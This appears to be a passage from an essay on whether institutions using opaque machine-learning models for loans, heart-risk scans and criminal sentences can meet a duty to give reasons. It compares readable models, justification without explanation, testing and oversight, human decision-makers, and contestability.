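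An adviser who had learned to predict the model's decisions could warn the applicant that it would probably refuse her again, or notice that it refused people with irregular incomes unusually often. But an adviser who couldn't state the model's rule couldn't tell her why it refused her, and the adviser's prediction would be as unexplained as the refusal. She could ask how often the adviser's predictions had been right, as a defendant can ask about a drug dog's test results, but they would have no reasons to discuss.

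She can argue with a picture or a number only after somebody turns it into a claim. If a heat map highlights the blood vessels in her eye and a doctor tells her these vessels led the network to predict heart trouble, she can ask for evidence. A score of −½ for debt is correct at both banks. But if an official at the strict bank told her the score meant she could get the loan by clearing her debts, she could show that this was false.

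People can challenge a decision more easily when the explanation is a counterfactual or a similar past case. They can object that the factor identified by the counterfactual shouldn't matter. If a bank shows a loan applicant a similar borrower who defaulted, she can reply that he had lost his job and she hasn't, much as lawyers distinguish one case from another. Such a reply depends on being able to understand the cases. A patient who can't interpret her own retinal photograph couldn't interpret the two most similar ones either.

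## What the duty to give reasons requires when the processing cannot be put into words

A bank can try factor scores, similar cases and translated activations and still be unable to say truthfully what counted against an applicant. It then has to decide whether it may use its model at all and, if so, what it owes the applicant. A clinic faces the same choice if it uses the retinal network to warn patients about heart disease, and so does a judge who gives a longer sentence partly because software labelled the defendant "high risk". They could give up opaque models, defend using them without explaining individual results, rely on tests and regulators, have a person decide and give reasons, or let people challenge a decision and have it rerun.

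### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision must be explained depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent who asks a child why she hit her brother expects an answer, because hitting does harm. If the parent asks why she suddenly started dancing, "I don't know" is enough. Robbins would apply the same test to machines.

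One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, so Robbins would judge it by its accuracy alone. (Robbins acknowledges in a note that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.) By this test, using a machine neither removes a bank's duty to give reasons for its refusals nor creates such a duty for a hospital.

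The test is harder to apply to an algorithm that classifies skin moles. Doctors find it difficult to say what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody makes them explain why they want a biopsy. Robbins therefore sees no need for an explanation from an algorithm that classifies moles better than they do. But this argument covers only the moles that the algorithm flags. If it classifies a malignant mole as harmless and nobody looks again, the patient may die. Whether a decision needs an explanation can therefore depend on what was decided and whether anyone will check it.

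### Using only models that people can read

For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins would ban machine learning and allow only rules written by people. Robbins argues that anyone who can judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable must already know which considerations are acceptable, and could program those instead. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and admissions test scores, and use machine learning to find the best way to combine them. The result could still be a formula that applicants can read.

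The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is less strict than Robbins and would allow learned models in high-stakes decisions if people can read them. According to Fleisher, Rudin argues that simple models, such as decision trees, are often about as accurate as deep networks. A bank with such a model doesn't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent the model, because people can see from the model itself how the score was calculated.

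People disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Buijsman cites four papers that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but many developers think deep networks have a large advantage in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Both could be right, because the loss of accuracy depends on the data. Babic and colleagues suggest checking whether a few measurements can stand in for the full data. A loan file is already a short list of named facts, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. A retinal photograph is much harder to reduce to a list, as Yamashita's team found with their 42 features.

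Suppose 50 of a clinic's patients have a dangerous heart condition, and a deep network would find 45 of them but a readable model only 35. If the clinic uses the readable model, it misses ten more people so that everyone can have an explanation. Most patients would probably object. A bank that gives up a little accuracy for a readable model will make some bad loans and refuse some good customers, but the customers it wrongly refuses can find the mistake and apply again.

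A readable rule can also be a bad one. Babic and colleagues imagine a formula for allocating donated kidneys that is clear and fair, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system needn't make people trust it. The example also shows why readability is useful, because if the formula were opaque, patients might never find out that their car counted against them.

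### The charge of rationalization

A bank that wants to keep its opaque model could add a simple explanation afterwards, using a tool such as LIME. Babic and colleagues call this a rationalization, meaning an account that fits the result but isn't how the model reached it. Part of their argument is that a straight line can run close to a curve near one point, but not along its whole length. Suppose another £1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 2 points if she already owes £5,000, but by 12 points if she owes £20,000. LIME would produce a formula that gives debt a small weight when explaining a refusal at £5,000, and another that gives it a large weight at £20,000, although the same model made both decisions and used neither formula.

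Fleisher replies that scientists also use models that misrepresent what they explain. For example, a physicist can treat a planet as a single point and still explain its orbit. A simplified account can therefore give people real understanding, even if it calculates differently from the original and doesn't match it perfectly. In the debt example, each applicant learns from her formula roughly how much debt matters for someone in her position.

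This answers the claim that after-the-fact accounts can never explain, but it doesn't show that any particular account is good. Physicists know that they can treat a planet as a point when working out orbits but not when explaining tides. A bank similarly needs to know where LIME's formula fails, and it has to rerun the real model to find out. It should also tell applicants that the formula is an approximation that holds only for cases like theirs.

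### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues propose giving people normative reasons, which justify a decision, instead of promising them motivating reasons, which are what actually led to it. They argue that people can trust a reliable system whose use is justified, even if nobody can explain how it works. They compare this approach to that of an American appeal court, which generally reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what moved the judge.

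Their main example is Tom, who is 57th in a queue for a kidney and wants to know why. They would ask how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients, rather than describe the algorithm. They would also insist that his race play no part. Suppose the first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Even without knowing anything about the algorithm, Tom, who is Black, could see that this is very hard to justify.

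Another example from Babic and colleagues suggests that justification and explanation are harder to separate. In a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be right if white patients are simply sicker, but it may well be wrong if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out which is true before it can defend the result, so it has to explain part of how the result came about. They also concede that an appeal court would care about a judge's real motive if there were evidence of a bribe.

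*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* applies a similar idea, "justifiable AI", to credit scoring. It distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from how they defend it, and argues that applicants need the defence. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't just report that the expert has decided the matter. Similarly, a bank would have to set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument linking them to the refusal. The article cites in support the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles applicants to an explanation of the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

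The comparison with an expert is incomplete because a judge can ask the expert for grounds and repeat them in the judgment. If a bank's model gives no grounds, the bank can list facts that would support a refusal, but it doesn't know whether those facts led to this refusal.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, largely avoid this problem because they use "justification" to mean a statement of the norms and values behind the use of a system. They distinguish this from generated text that rationalizes a single result. They think a justification should present several points of view and invite people to disagree.

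Kolářová and Schmude illustrate this with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One information sheet lists arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency says guided the system's development, and they suggest adding a sheet on whether the system follows those principles. A jobseeker could use these sheets to argue against the system, but she couldn't learn from them why it gave her a low rating.

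### Relying on tests and public oversight

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood, such as aspirin and lithium. According to Buijsman, London argues that hospitals that prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one will leave some diseases undiagnosed and send other patients for unnecessary tests. London thinks this preference is unjustified where doctors don't understand the underlying causes anyway.

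Durán developed a theory that supports this conclusion, first with Formanek and later with the ethicist Karin Jongsma. According to *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing a system's output if a reliable process produced it. A good test score isn't enough to show reliability, which also depends on evidence about how developers built and maintained the system, and whether experts think the input can indicate what the system claims to detect. Software that predicts criminality from faces would fail this last condition, however well it tested, because experts know that face shape doesn't reliably indicate criminality. The condition is sensible but can mislead, since experts also thought, wrongly, that X-rays couldn't reveal a patient's race.

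Tests alone may not satisfy those who think public institutions owe people reasons they can accept. Jocelyn Maclure grants that individual doctors and judges often can't explain their thinking, but argues that institutions make up for this with court proceedings and administrative review. Maclure sees no equivalent for opaque AI, so would require organizations to be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's well-being, rights or opportunities.

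Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that the equivalent already exists in medicine. Before a hospital uses a new tool, an ethics board may review the research, a regulator may check that the tool is safe and effective, and a public health system may assess whether it is worth the money. Professional guidelines and liability law then limit how doctors use it. These procedures give the public reasons for using the tool and chances to dispute those reasons, without requiring anyone to know how it works. Da Silva adds that patients should be told when a tool is opaque, just as they should be told when doctors don't fully understand a new drug.

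This reply is convincing for medical tools that go through such checks. Da Silva admits that not all do and that critics often find the standards of evidence too low. Da Silva also defends opaque tools only where the risk is fairly low. Banks and courts have no close equivalent to a clinical trial.

Publishing test results also does little to help people decide when to trust a system. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate agreed 75% of the time. In another, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. The group that saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to after it began making more mistakes. A clinic that relies on tests has to keep testing, because its staff may not notice when the system gets worse.

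### Having a person decide and give reasons

Buijsman's condition for using an opaque model is that people reach and explain the decision themselves. A human signature alone does not meet this condition, and Buijsman gives three examples of how an institution can meet it.

- *Sepsis:* The system doesn't predict whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and which tests to run next, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the results.
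- *Breast cancer screening:* One radiologist and an AI system examine each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either finds something suspicious, the patient has more tests. In a Swedish trial, this saved work and made the screening more sensitive.
- *Insurance claims:* A model approves the claims it scores highly. An employee assesses the rest without its help, and pays a good many of them.

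A bank could follow the insurance example by letting the model approve loans but never refuse them, and having an officer who hadn't seen the score decide the remaining applications. A refused applicant could then ask the officer for the reasons, which would be the officer's own. She might still object to how the model sorted the applications. If it sent most people from one neighbourhood to the officer, they would wait longer and face closer scrutiny, and nobody could tell them why the model had sent them there.

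If the officer sees the score first, the main danger is rubber-stamping. The recruiters who did worse with a more accurate AI appeared to put in less effort, and Buijsman cites another experiment in which people followed an AI's financial advice even when it contradicted their own assessment. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* notes that Dutch authorities wrongly treated families as risks in childcare benefit cases because "computer said so". An official who defers to the score may sincerely offer reasons afterwards, even though the decision was based on the score.

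A language model makes it easier to hide this. The same article says a language model could turn an applicant's file and the output of a tool like LIME into a convincing justification, and warns that such models can present false information as fact. It proposes adding logical rules about common credit cases in the hope of reducing this risk. Such rules could stop a letter from misstating the bank's policy, but not from citing a real policy that played no part in the refusal.

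Babic and colleagues think institutions shouldn't automate justifications at all, because no amount of data can settle which moral principle should come first. A bank has a more immediate reason for caution, because a letter from a model that can argue for either outcome gives the officer no reason to reconsider the decision. Officers could write down their reasons before they see the score, and use the language model only to improve the wording. This would also close the testimony gap, since an officer would vouch for the letter.

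A judge is in a harder position. In *Loomis*, American courts accepted the use of a secret risk score where the sentence also had a separate rationale. But a judge who has seen a "high risk" label can't easily know what sentence would have seemed right without it.

### Letting people contest a decision

An institution could instead focus on giving people the means to get wrong decisions changed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. They ask how well counterfactuals meet this standard for three kinds of error.

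A job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white has strong grounds for a discrimination complaint. But software that looks for the easiest way to change a result will tend to suggest something he can act on, such as getting another year's experience. Both explanations can be true, and an employer has an obvious motive to report only the second. Checking for discrimination also means changing traits both singly and together, because a model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two traits give three combinations to test, five give 31, and ten give 1,023.

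In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The prediction makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can argue that the pattern doesn't fit him and that he is one of the few patients the model gets wrong. He can do this without knowing how the model works, though he needs to know a fair amount of medicine.

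A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could more easily show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

One proposal is to let people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. An applicant who suspected her postcode had counted against her could test this directly, so the bank would no longer choose which counterfactuals she saw. The bank would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers might let someone reconstruct the model or learn private information about other people. Better-off applicants might also be quicker to use what they learned to game the system.

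Cost is an obvious objection, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost would be too much. Kolářová and Schmude raise the deeper objection that institutions should be responsible for checking whether their decisions are right, and that individual complaints can't fix a faulty system. If a bank relies on complaints to find its mistakes, it will miss those that affect people who don't complain.

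"What if" questions would hardly help a patient who can't interpret her retinal photograph. But she could ask for a second photograph, to see whether the warning was a fluke, or for an ordinary heart test that doesn't involve the network.

### Three decisions compared

The table shows what each response can secure. *Error correction* means people can get a wrong decision put right. *Guidance* means they learn how to get a better result next time. *Respect* means the institution treats them as people who deserve an answer. *Legitimacy* means the institution uses its power within proper rules and limits.

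| Response | Loan refusal | Heart-risk scan | Criminal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a readable model | Error correction, guidance and respect; legitimacy if the rule is fair | Respect, but possibly more missed disease | Error correction and respect; legitimacy if the law allows the factors used |
| Justify without explaining | Legitimacy for the policy; some respect | Legitimacy for using the network | Legitimacy for using scores in general, but not for this sentence |
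| Rely on tests and oversight | Fewer errors overall, but no correction of hers and no guidance | Fewer errors overall; legitimacy if regulators check properly | Little, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if free |
| Have a person give reasons | All four, if the officer decides without the score | Error correction through further tests; respect | Respect, legitimacy and grounds for appeal, if the judge's reasons are independent |
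| Allow contest and rerun | Error correction, respect and some guidance | Error correction through a second test; little guidance | Error correction and respect, if the defendant has expert help |

Guidance matters less for the criminal sentence than for the loan, because the criminal law already sets out what people must not do. A defendant also can't change past convictions, however clearly the court explains how they affect the score.

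An institution can combine several of these responses. A bank could use a readable model, show applicants their files and let them test changes. A clinic could keep its more accurate network, provided it keeps testing the network and uses a warning only as a reason to order an ordinary heart test. The doctor could then discuss that test's result with the patient, even if neither knew what the network had detected in her eye.

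A court has no such follow-up test for what a defendant will do in future, so it can't easily check an opaque score against results. The judge may also be unable to ignore the score after seeing it. The safest course is therefore to use a score that both sides can read and dispute, or to use no score.
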